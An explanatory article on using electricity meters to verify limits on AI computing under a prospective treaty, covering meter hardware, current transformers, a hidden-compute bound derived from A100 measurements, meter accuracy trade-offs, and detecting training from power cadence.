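# Clamp-on current sensors and inline revenue-grade meters for monitoring AI data center power under a treaty

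## What a treaty meter measures and how power reaches AI chips

An electricity meter measures the voltage and current in a circuit and calculates how much energy has passed through it. Data centers already contain many such meters, for billing and for managing load. AI governance researchers have proposed that, if states agreed to limit how much computing goes into AI, outside inspectors could meter the electricity that a data center's AI chips draw and compare it with the work its operator declares. The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center, and the verifier is the outside party that checks compliance. A metering point is one place in the power chain where the verifier measures voltage and current, together with all the devices used there.

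The usual contrast between clamp-on sensors and revenue-grade meters is slightly wrong at the currents a data center uses. A clamp-on sensor opens and closes around a live conductor, so it can be installed without disconnecting anything. A revenue-grade meter keeps its errors within a published class accurate enough for billing, and installing one normally means opening the circuit.

### Why meter electricity at all

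Every arithmetic operation on a chip costs energy, so the total energy sets some kind of budget for the total work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where $P$ is the power drawn, $F$ the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy each operation costs, and $P_0$ everything else (idle draw, cooling, moving data in and out). The meter gives only $P$. The verifier wants $F$.

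A verifier could also estimate $F$ from the chips' built-in counters, which record how busy the chips are and would be a much more direct source. But the operator controls the silicon and firmware that produce those readings, and tamper-resistant versions that a verifier could trust do not exist yet, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. Cryptographic proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and schemes that send test problems to the chips run them on the operator's hardware. A meter on the feed cable avoids these problems because its reading reaches the verifier without passing through anything the operator has programmed.

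A sensor outside the chip also works on chips that are already in service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this one of its main arguments for such sensors: nobody can retrofit security features into finished silicon, whereas a separate sensor can have a simple design and a supply chain chosen for security. The operator's concern is that a foreign device in the power room could hide espionage or sabotage functions. The paper suggests that both sides vet one open design, that the operator scan the devices and take a random sample apart, and that inspectors read the logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already do.

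Power metering gives only an imprecise measure of computation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought it should be possible to estimate a data center's computation reasonably well from its energy use, though they warned that coarse measurements might catch only large violations. That now looks optimistic if the operator is trying to cheat, because later measurements by Kimpson and colleagues show that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume the adversary is a well-resourced state and say that recognizing the type of work from its power draw is also "likely difficult". They think it could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. Metering therefore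 suits an agreement that can tolerate a modest share of undeclared computing, and it needs to be combined with other evidence.

### Three ways to account for the computing

Baker and colleagues call the general task compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much AI computing took place, then checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. The meter helps only with the estimate. The verifier needs other methods, such as re-running random pieces of a declared training run on trusted chips, to establish that the declared work happened. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting in an appendix.

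Option A counts chip-hours. The verifier uses the sensors to work out how many hours the chips were active, and then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared model operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{MFU}}$$

MFU, or model FLOP utilization, is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into operations the AI model strictly requires. The verifier assumes a high MFU so that it does not credit an efficient operator with more chip-hours than a run needed. If a chip's peak is 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour, and the assumed MFU is 60%, a declared run of 2.16 × 10²⁴ operations accounts for one million chip-hours. But an honest operator that reached only 50%, a common figure in training, would have used 1.2 million chip-hours, and 200,000 of them would look suspicious.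 Baker and colleagues propose to reduce this problem by estimating the best MFU achievable in practice and helping operators reach it.

Option B estimates the number of operations from energy use. The verifier multiplies power by the chips' efficiency (operations per joule) and adds up the results over time. The total covers all hardware operations, including those that repeat an earlier calculation because recomputing was quicker than fetching the result from memory. Training often recomputes results this way, so the agreement has to cap the number of hardware operations per required operation. The strictest cap, one to one, makes training noticeably less efficient. Inference (running a finished model) does not normally involve recomputation, so Option B fits it better.

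Efficiency is the hard part to estimate because it varies with the workload. A power reading may show only that the chip did one number of operations if it was training, or a different number if it was serving users. Baker and colleagues give an example of how an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server could have done 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have run A on the first server and B on the second, for 100 operations each, but actually runs B on the first and A on the second, for 200 each. This hides as much work as it declares. Baker and colleagues propose accepting only combinations of claims that use the servers about as efficiently as possible.

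Under Option C, the verifier examines the pattern of power draw over time, possibly alongside other measurements such as data traffic. Each verified workload should have an expected physical signature, and the verifier accepts the chip-hours that match one. To learn the signatures, the verifier could run the workloads on similar hardware in a secured cluster, though a manufacturer could have planted a backdoor in that hardware. An operator might also be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and nobody seems to have established how hard that would be.

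The three options have very different metering requirements. For Option A, the meter mostly has to distinguish busy chips from idle ones. Option B requires an accurate energy total, which justifies the cost of a billing-class meter. Option C requires fast sampling, which isn't needed for billing.

No AI agreement in force appears to require a meter for any of them, and none of the reports cited in this paragraph mentions electricity. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, needs ratification by five states, at least three of them Council members, before it takes effect, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.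 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an understanding between the United States and China about military decisions. An emergency mechanism between the two countries for reporting AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies provides for internal controls and an external auditor, with the first deadlines at the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

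States have not yet written the agreement that a treaty meter would help verify. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods to need years of research before they can be used. Metering is unusual because electricians already install the basic hardware routinely. The tamper protection and the methods for inferring computing work from power use are still undeveloped.

### Power, energy and why current is not enough

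Power is the rate at which a circuit delivers energy, measured in watts, or joules per second. A one-kilowatt load running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. With direct current, power is voltage times current.

Grid electricity alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second. If the current peaks before or after the voltage, or has a distorted waveform, the circuit delivers less real power than the product of voltage and current. Power factor is the ratio of real power to that product. A value of 1 means that all of the current contributes to delivering real power.

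Large loads use three-phase supply: three live conductors, whose voltages peak a third of a cycle apart. When the load is evenly spread across them,

$$P = \sqrt{3} \times V \times I \times \text{PF}$$

where $V$ is the voltage between any two live conductors, $I$ the current in each, and PF the power factor. Consider a rack of AI servers on a 415 V supply, drawing 170 A in each conductor at a power factor of 0.98. Its power is 1.732 × 415 × 170 × 0.98, or about 119.8 kW. Over 24 hours it uses roughly 2,870 kWh.

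Suppose the verifier has only a current sensor, which shows 170 A. If the power factor is 0.90, the rack is drawing 110 kW, but at a higher power factor the same current could mean nearly 120 kW. The difference of nearly 10 kW is about what an eight-chip server of NVIDIA's H100 generation draws at full load.

Measuring only current and assuming a standard voltage can give the wrong power. Server power supplies draw whatever current they need to deliver a given power, so the current falls when the voltage rises. If an operator raised its supply voltage by 5%, a current-only reading would understate the power by almost 5%. A separate meter is meant to avoid relying on numbers the operator controls, and the supply voltage is one of them. The metering point therefore needs a voltage connection as well, with current and voltage sampled together. As a result, a clamp-on installation rarely avoids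 contact with live parts. The current sensor goes around the insulation, but the voltage leads have to reach the conductor or terminals already wired to it.

Current alone may still reveal patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from a single NVIDIA H200 NVL, a GPU (the usual kind of AI chip). This use of current is closer to Option C than to energy accounting, which would also require voltage.

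### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage, because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which allows thinner cables. A substation steps it down to medium voltage. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers and switches) divides it among transformers near the data halls, which step it down to between 400 and 480 V. A low-voltage switchboard then feeds the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for the few minutes that backup generators may need to start. The power then travels to the rows of racks, often along busway (enclosed metal bars with boxes that tap off a supply for each rack). Power supplies in the rack convert it to direct current at around 50 V, and regulators beside each chip lower that to less than 1 V.

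The voltages below are typical and vary by country and design. The currents are calculated from the example loads, using a power factor of 0.98 at the busway and the rack feed and 1 for all other loads given in kilowatts or megawatts.

| Stage | Typical voltage | Example load | Current per conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 138 kV | 100 MW site | about 420 A |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 13.8 kV | one 2.5 MVA transformer | about 105 A |
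| Low-voltage switchboard | 415 V | the same transformer's output | about 3,480 A |
| UPS output | 415 V | one 1 MVA unit | about 1,390 A |
| Busway | 415 V | five 120 kW racks | about 850 A |
| Rack feed | 415 V | one 120 kW rack | about 170 A |
| Bars inside the rack | 50 V direct current | the same rack | about 2,400 A |
| Chip | 0.8 V direct current | one 1 kW chip | about 1,250 A |

(MVA, megavolt-amperes, is the product of voltage and current before the power factor comes in.)

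Many sites supply each rack through two separate paths, the A and B feeds, and either can carry the whole load. The feeds typically share the load in normal operation, so a meter on only one would miss about half the energy. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, since a meter measures only the power that passes it.

### Current transformers, and what "inline" really means

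A current of 3,480 A is too large for an ordinary meter, so a current transformer first scales it down. The transformer is a ring of magnetic material around the conductor, wound with many turns of fine wire. The alternating current in the conductor magnetizes the ring back and forth, which drives a much smaller current through the winding. The more turns the winding has, the smaller this current is. A transformer with a ratio of 4000 to 5 reduces 3,480 A to 4.35 A, which an ordinary meter can read. No metal connects the two circuits. Only a changing current produces this effect, so a conventional current transformer cannot measure the steady direct current inside a rack.

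The contrast between clamp-on sensors and inline revenue-grade meters is misleading here, because at nearly every place where a verifier might want billing accuracy, the revenue-grade meter also reads a current transformer. In a house, the load current does pass through the billing meter, but utilities switch to current transformers above a certain size of supply. The limit is customarily about 100 A per phase in Britain and 200 A in much of North America, where some utilities allow direct connection up to 320 or 400 A. An agreement would have to take the exact limit from the utility concerned, but the switchboard, UPS and busway currents in the table are well above all of these figures. At the grid connection and in the medium-voltage switchgear, the voltage rules out direct connection whatever the current. Only the single rack feed falls in the range where practice differs.

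The two arrangements differ in how the sensor gets around the conductor. A solid-core current transformer has an unbroken ring, so an electrician must turn the power off, disconnect one end of the cable or bar, and thread it through. A split-core current transformer opens and closes around the conductor, as does a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop with no iron in it. "Inline" therefore describes any meter that requires opening the circuit to install, even if the load current never enters the meter, and "clamp-on" describes a sensor that can be installed without opening it. Many revenue-grade meters accept a signal from a split-core transformer as readily as from a solid-core one, though the sensor's errors then add to the meter's own.

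## Deciding how accurate the energy total must be

A more accurate meter helps the verifier only when the meter is one of the larger sources of uncertainty, and often it is not. The same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation. Unless the verifier can narrow that range by other means, a meter that is wrong by 5% is nearly as useful as one that is wrong by 0.2%. With strong additional checks, the operator could hide almost twice as much computation with the 5% meter as with the 0.2% meter.

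Kimpson and colleagues' formula for quantifying this uses only the energy total over some period. The shape of the power trace might also help the verifier recognize training, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores this with synthetic data. Recognizing training this way depends more on the meter's sampling rate than on its accuracy.

### From energy to hidden operations

At any moment, power equals the energy per operation times the rate of operations, plus overhead. Adding this up over an observation window of length $T$ gives the energy $E$:

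$$E = \bar{r}_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + \bar{r}_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{hid}} + E_0$$

Here $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the number of declared operations and $C_{\text{hid}}$ is the number of hidden ones. The two $\bar{r}$ terms are the average energy per operation of each kind, and $E_0$ is the overhead energy.

The verifier reads $E$ from the meter. The formula assumes the verifier also knows $C_{\text{dec}}$, because some other method has confirmed that the declared work happened. The verifier knows at best a range for every other quantity on the right-hand side.

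Suppose an honest operator's declared work takes as much energy per operation as it possibly could, and the overhead is also as high as possible. The verifier has to accept the resulting total, or it would accuse honest operators. But if the declared work and the overhead really took as little energy as possible, the operator has some energy to spare before the total looks suspicious. The spare energy, divided by the least energy a hidden operation can take, gives the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading allows. As a fraction of the chip's capacity, this energy limit is

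$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{r_c} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_c\,F_{\max}}$$

Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. If declared work takes up a fraction $h$ of the chip's capacity, at most $1-h$ of the time is left. The chip may run faster in the number format used for the hidden work, so the capacity limit is

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1-h)\,\gamma$$

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The values below are for an NVIDIA A100 and assume that declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) and hidden work uses 8-bit integers (int8). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

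| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Declared operations divided by the most the chip could do in the window | 0 to 1, chosen by the operator |
| $r_{\max}$, $r_{\min}$ | Most and least energy a declared operation can take | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| $r_c$ | Least energy a hidden operation can take | 0.51 pJ |
| $\Delta P_0$ | Highest possible overhead power minus the lowest | 41.2 W |
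| $F_{\max}$ | Published peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| $\gamma$ | Peak rate in the hidden work's format divided by $F_{\max}$ | 2 |

For example, suppose the declared work uses 30% of an A100's capacity, or 93.6 trillion operations a second. At 1.10 to 2.19 pJ each, those operations take between 103 and 205 W, a range of 102 W. Uncertainty in the overhead adds another 41 W. The total of about 143 W is enough for 281 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, or 0.90 of the chip's capacity. The capacity limit is higher, at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the energy limit applies and β is 0.90.

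More declared work means more doubt about energy, but it leaves less room on the chip. β is therefore highest where the two limits meet. Writing $s$ for $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/r_c$ and $b$ for $\Delta P_0/(r_c F_{\max})$, the worst case is

$$\beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}$$

With the A100 values, this comes to 1.16, when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. A value above 1 means the meter could miss more hidden operations than the chip could do in the declared format at full capacity. This is possible because the chip does int8 operations twice as fast as fp16 ones. The β values below are also worst cases unless they refer to a particular level of declared work.

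### Where the A100 figures come from

A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, so the energy an operation takes depends on how many of them switch and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues write this as

$$r \approx \kappa\,\alpha\,C_{\text{eff}}\,V^2$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the number format, $\alpha$ on how much switching the data cause, $C_{\text{eff}}$ on how far the data travel through the chip's memory, and $V$ is the supply voltage. The operator controls all four, and a power meter measures none of them.

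To measure how much each factor matters, they ran the same matrix multiplication (the main calculation in AI models) on one A100 in five number formats, with six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data by 1.88 and the memory arrangement by 1.04. They couldn't measure the effect of voltage because the cluster didn't let them set the clock speed. They assume a factor of about 1.5, because chip voltage typically varies by around 10% either way.

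Across all the formats, an operation took from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ applies only if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in fp16, so even the β of 1.16 requires that check in addition to the meter reading.

Other researchers have also found that the numbers being multiplied can greatly affect power. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67% depending on the values in them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this evidence and reports that the run with random values was also about 4% slower than the one with fixed values, so the energy per operation differed by nearly 75%. It also describes 2024 experiments by Gregersen and colleagues, who found power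 changes approaching 40% on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on three other NVIDIA models. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one chip, though its size may vary.

To estimate overhead, Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100's power in five idle states, from a chip that had not yet loaded any program to one that had just finished heavy work. Idle power ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. They then widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for error in the chip's own power reading. The widened range spans 41.2 W, which is the figure in the table.

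The 0.51 pJ figure for hidden work comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers added increasing amounts of int8 work to a fixed ten-second window and measured how much the total energy rose per added operation. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have included the idle power that the chip draws anyway.

The approach treats power as rising in a straight line with the rate of operations, which is only partly true. A straight line fitted well for matrix multiplications limited by the speed of arithmetic, but the points scattered much more when other cases were included. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) also doesn't expect a straight line when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and it covers only training that is not held up in this way. However, β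 requires only that each hidden operation add at least $r_c$ to the energy, whatever else the chip is doing, so a single line does not have to fit every workload.

An operator may not be able to hide as much as the formula allows, because the formula assumes the most favorable value for the operator of every unknown, and no real job may achieve that. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on a second A100 with pairs of runs that used almost the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work and the other added undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total enough to cause an alarm. The formula gives 0.72 at that level of declared work. The real worst case for this chip should therefore be between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure relies on NVIDIA's published peak speeds, and would be 0.91 with the speeds the test programs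 actually reached.

### Additional checks and their conditions

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table includes the checks and conditions of the rows above it.

| Check or assumption added | β | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work confirmed | 1.16 | The declared work really ran, and in the declared format |
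| Declared work re-run on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 | The verifier knows the clock speed and memory behavior of the monitored chips, and energy per operation on its own hardware differs by no more than about 0.05 pJ |
| Hidden work assumed to resemble real AI work | 0.071 | Each hidden operation takes at least 2.53 pJ, as in the workloads tested |
| Overhead limited to that of a chip in use | 0.059 | The chip has a program and data loaded throughout the window |

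The verifier can greatly narrow the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ by re-running the declared work on the same data and measuring the energy it takes. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 pJ. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, or 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, which would bring β to between 0.29 and 0.32. Hardware from a different manufacturer might differ by much more, and a difference of 0.2 pJ would put β at about 0.54.

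The condition about clock speed is the hardest to meet. A chip's voltage rises and falls with its clock speed, so if the verifier re-runs the work at a different speed from the operator, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. β then stays at around 1, and re-running the work achieves very little. The operator could agree to lock the clock speed, the chip could report it in a form the verifier trusts, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, so all the values below 1.16 in the table depend on a capability that verifiers do not yet have.

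The next reduction in β, from 0.34 to 0.071, rests on the assumption that the operator would want to hide useful computation. The 0.51 pJ per hidden operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of a language model, Pythia-6.9B, on real text in two configurations. Each additional operation took at least 2.53 pJ, so the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many. They don't claim that all useful computation takes this much energy, so the parties to an agreement that relied on the lower β would have to justify the assumption for the kinds of work the agreement is meant to limit.

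A milder assumption is that the hidden work runs in fp16, like the declared work. This might suit an agreement concerned mainly with secret training of frontier models, since training one from scratch in int8 is considered very unlikely. Under this assumption, β is 0.66 if the declared work is not re-run and 0.23 if it is. The assumption is an alternative to the one about realistic AI work, so the two reductions cannot be combined.

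The last step excludes the lowest idle reading, because it applies to a chip that has never loaded a program, not one that is working throughout the window. The lowest relevant reading is then 73.4 W, and $\Delta P_0$ falls to 31.3 W. Uncertainty about overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059.

### Limits of the measurements

All these numbers come from one GPU model, the A100 from 2020, in one cluster. Newer chips support number formats with fewer bits, which could increase $\gamma$. The formula would still apply, but someone would have to measure its inputs again for each kind of chip covered by the agreement.

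The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip rather than an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 GPUs and checked some against an external meter. They found errors of about ±5%. They also found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 samples power during only a quarter of the running time. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know whether the energy counter has the same gap. In most of their tests, Kimpson and colleagues kept the load steady for about 1.5 seconds at a time, which should reduce the error from any such gap. They could not deliberately vary the clock speed, so the true range of energy per operation is probably wider than the one they measured, and β is probably higher too.

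The biggest gap is the lack of a result for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can decide how to spread the declared work among them, and the worst case depends on that decision. Multiplying the result for one chip by the number of chips may therefore be wrong, and Kimpson and colleagues leave this question open.

### What meter error adds

The derivation of β assumes a perfect meter. This is reasonable when the error is random noise, which averages out over a long enough window, but not when it is a gain error, in which the meter multiplies every reading by a slightly wrong factor. A meter that reads 1% low today will probably read 1% low all month, so measuring for longer doesn't help.

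Suppose the verifier knows only that the gain error is somewhere within ±$m$. An honest operator drawing power $P$ might have a meter that reads high, so the verifier can't raise an alarm until the reading exceeds $(1+m)P$. But if the meter actually reads low, the true power at that reading is

$$\frac{1+m}{1-m}\,P \approx (1+2m)\,P$$

The extra slack is therefore about $2mP$. The A100 has a rated maximum of 400 W, so an error of ±1% adds 8 W. An operator can use this slack in the same way as uncertainty about the overhead, and it belongs in the same term of the formula.

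The figures below are original arithmetic that applies this reasoning to the A100 measurements, and they do not appear in the paper. One correction is necessary first. The overhead ranges of 41.2 W and 31.3 W already include an allowance for a ±5% error in the chip's own readings, and adding the external meter's error on top would count measurement error twice. The calculation therefore starts from the idle power that Kimpson and colleagues actually measured. The range is 33.3 W for the weakest set of checks (96.2 minus 62.9) and 22.8 W for the strongest (96.2 minus 73.4). The second term of the energy limit becomes

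$$b = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{idle}} + 2m \times 400\ \text{W}}{r_c\,F_{\max}}$$

where $\Delta P_{\text{idle}}$ is the measured range. The denominator is 159 W with the weakest checks, where $r_c$ is 0.51 pJ, and 789 W with the strongest, where it is 2.53 pJ.

| Gain error | Extra slack per chip | β, weakest checks | β, strongest checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 W | 1.13 | 0.048 |
| ±0.2% | 1.6 W | 1.14 | 0.050 |
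| ±0.5% | 4 W | 1.15 | 0.053 |
| ±1% | 8 W | 1.16 | 0.058 |
| ±2% | 16 W | 1.18 | 0.068 |
| ±5% | 40 W | 1.26 | 0.098 |

The error $m$ includes everything between the conductor and the recorded number, including the current sensor, the voltage connection and the meter's electronics. The table assumes that the chip is the only load on the circuit and constantly draws its full 400 W, so it overstates the effect for a chip that is often idle.

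### When a better meter is worth having

With only the weakest checks, replacing a ±5% meter with a ±0.2% one lowers β from 1.26 to 1.14. Either way, the verifier cannot rule out hidden work exceeding a full chip's worth. It would do better to spend the money on finding out the clock speed.

The meter often has no effect in this situation. If the declared work uses half of the chip's capacity, the capacity limit is 1.0 and the energy limit is about 1.3. The smaller limit applies, and improving the meter changes only the larger one. With the weakest checks, the meter has no effect whenever the declared work uses more than about 42% of capacity.

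Even when the operator cooperates fully, the relation between computation and energy is less certain than an ordinary meter's reading. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) predicted the power of servers with eight H100 chips from the operations needed for each training step. One of the servers drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test. The predictions were off by 11.4% on average, more than twice the largest meter error in the table. Part of that error must come from the measure of computation used, which did not account for how quickly the steps followed one another. Even so, the result suggests that a precise energy total does not guarantee a precise count of operations.

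A better meter starts to matter once the verifier can re-run the declared work under the right conditions. With that check and none of the later assumptions, the same arithmetic gives a β of 0.29 for a perfect meter, 0.32 for a ±0.5% meter and 0.53 for a ±5% meter. Each percentage point of gain error adds about 0.05 to β, more than at any other stage.

Under the strongest checks, each percentage point of meter error adds only about 0.01, but the starting value is so low that a ±5% meter doubles it. Improving the meter from ±5% to ±1% therefore makes a substantial difference. Going from ±0.5% to ±0.2% lowers the value by only 0.003, because a ±0.5% meter contributes just 4 W of uncertainty and the 22.8 W of uncertainty about idle power remains. The meter's contribution would equal the idle-power uncertainty at a gain error of about ±2.9%.

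A total error of around ±0.5% therefore seems a sensible target if the verifier expects to have the strongest checks. A tighter requirement would make more sense if the verifier could also measure the overhead directly. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted on-site measurement of overhead would leave only the 8.5 W allowance for instrument error and reduce β to 0.030. If the meter's gain error were the only remaining uncertainty about overhead, β would range from 0.022 at ±0.2% to 0.070 at ±5%.

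Whether such differences matter to an agreement depends on the scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the single-chip figures held for a facility with 10,000 A100s. With a β of 0.053, the operator could hide work equal to the full-time output of 530 chips, and a ±5% meter would raise that to 980. The states would have to decide whether either number is small enough for the rule they want to enforce.

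The 0.5% target also depends on how much other equipment shares the metered circuit. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) connected a calibrated external meter to a server with four H100 chips and subtracted the power that its processors, memory and GPUs reported. The unexplained remainder was 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W when its processors and memory were heavily loaded. That 158 W difference is about 40 W per GPU, as much as the slack from a ±5% gain error on a 400 W A100. At such a metering point, improving accuracy from ±1% to ±0.2% would remove only 6.4 W of slack per A100, and the verifier would gain more from understanding the rest of the server. Each additional kind of equipment on the circuit adds uncertainty because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier has to estimate its consumption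 and subtract it.

The verifier also needs an accurate meter on its own hardware. When it re-runs declared work, any gain error in that meter causes the same percentage error in its estimate of the energy per operation. For an operation that takes 2 pJ, a 1% error is 0.02 pJ, or 40% of the 0.05 pJ allowed for differences between the two sites. Checking both meters against the same reference instrument would reduce this problem, because the comparison depends on the meters agreeing with each other. A verifier that could run a known job on the monitored chips might avoid the problem altogether, because the same gain error would affect both the known job and the declared work. It would still have to make sure that the operator didn't change the clock speed between the two jobs.

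With many meters, some errors may cancel. If 100 racks each have a meter with an independent error, the percentage error in the combined total should be about a tenth of a typical single meter's. But meters from the same production batch may all be wrong in the same direction. An operator with accurate meters of its own could also find out which of the verifier's meters read low and put undeclared work on those racks. The verifier should therefore set the accuracy requirement for each metering point separately and not count on errors averaging out across the site.

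## Deciding how fast the meter must sample

An accurate energy total helps the verifier estimate how much computation took place, within the limit that β sets, but gives much less information about what kind it was. An agreement might let an operator serve finished models to users but restrict the training of new ones. A site that averages 80 MW for a month has the same energy total whether its chips were serving or training. To distinguish the two from outside, the verifier has to see how the power varies from moment to moment. How much of that variation is visible depends on how often the meter reports a reading and how long a period each reading averages over.

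A digital meter measures voltage and current thousands of times a second to follow the alternating waveform. It then combines those measurements into power readings, which it might report ten times a second or once every 15 minutes. Here, a meter's "sampling rate" means the rate of these power readings.

### The iteration cadence

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. Each chip processes a share of a batch of data, then exchanges the resulting corrections to the model with the other chips. No chip can start the next batch until the slowest one has finished. Power is high while the chips compute and lower while they communicate. This regular rise and fall is called the iteration cadence. Because power rises and falls at the same time for all the chips in the run, the swings add up across the facility.

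Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled the cycle to study its effect on the grid. In their model, a run repeats the cycle at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz (cycles per second), computing takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% on average during communication. They based these values on published studies because recordings from the newest facilities were not public.

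Other sources describe deeper and slower swings. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of an iteration, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which presents hardware for smoothing such loads. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses iteration times of 1 to 10 seconds (0.1 to 1 Hz) for training on H100 chips.

The rhythm of a workload's power draw can reach the grid connection. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of grid recordings by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a regular swing at about 0.40 Hz. Analysis of the full record traced the swing, which at first looked like a grid stability problem, to data center workloads. This is evidence that a meter at the site boundary can detect a workload's rhythm, but it doesn't show whether a verifier could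 tell training from other work.

Serving users should not normally produce such a steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones. The power still fluctuates, often strongly, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies.

### Why a billing interval erases the cadence

Utilities commonly bill large customers on average power over 15 minutes. If a training run completes one iteration per second, each reading averages over 900 iterations, so it doesn't show the highs and lows in power within each one.

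For a power swing that rises and falls smoothly at frequency $f$, averaging over a window of $\tau$ seconds leaves this fraction of its size:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

Suppose a run's power draw swings by 30 MW at 1 Hz. With a half-second window, $\pi f\tau$ is 1.57, its sine is 1, and the fraction is 1/1.57, or 0.64, so the readings swing by about 19 MW. With a one-second window, $\pi f\tau$ is 3.14, its sine is zero, and the swing disappears from the readings. Every window contains exactly one full cycle, so every average is the same.

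| Cadence | 0.1 s window | 0.5 s window | 1 s window | 15 min window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 99.6% | 90% | 64% | below 0.1% |
| 1.0 Hz | 98% | 64% | 0% | below 0.1% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | 30% | 21% | below 0.1% |

A 30 MW swing at around 1 Hz changes a 15-minute average by no more than about 11 kW. That is far less than the possible error of a meter accurate to 0.2%, which is 200 kW on a 100 MW load. Even a perfectly accurate meter would not reveal the swing, because it would produce only one reading for about every 900 cycles, and no analysis can reconstruct the cycles from that.

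Slow sampling shows whether a site is drawing a high, steady load for weeks, as large training runs do. But climate simulations and financial modeling also draw this kind of load, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). As of April 2026, that review had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), by the researchers who derived β, gives an estimate. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one using Ko and Zhu's model. One large job used 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs (which adapt an existing model) shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the verifier had to work out which from five minutes of meter readings.

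Searching for a fixed frequency works badly because the speed of a real run varies. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a signal whose frequency drifts.

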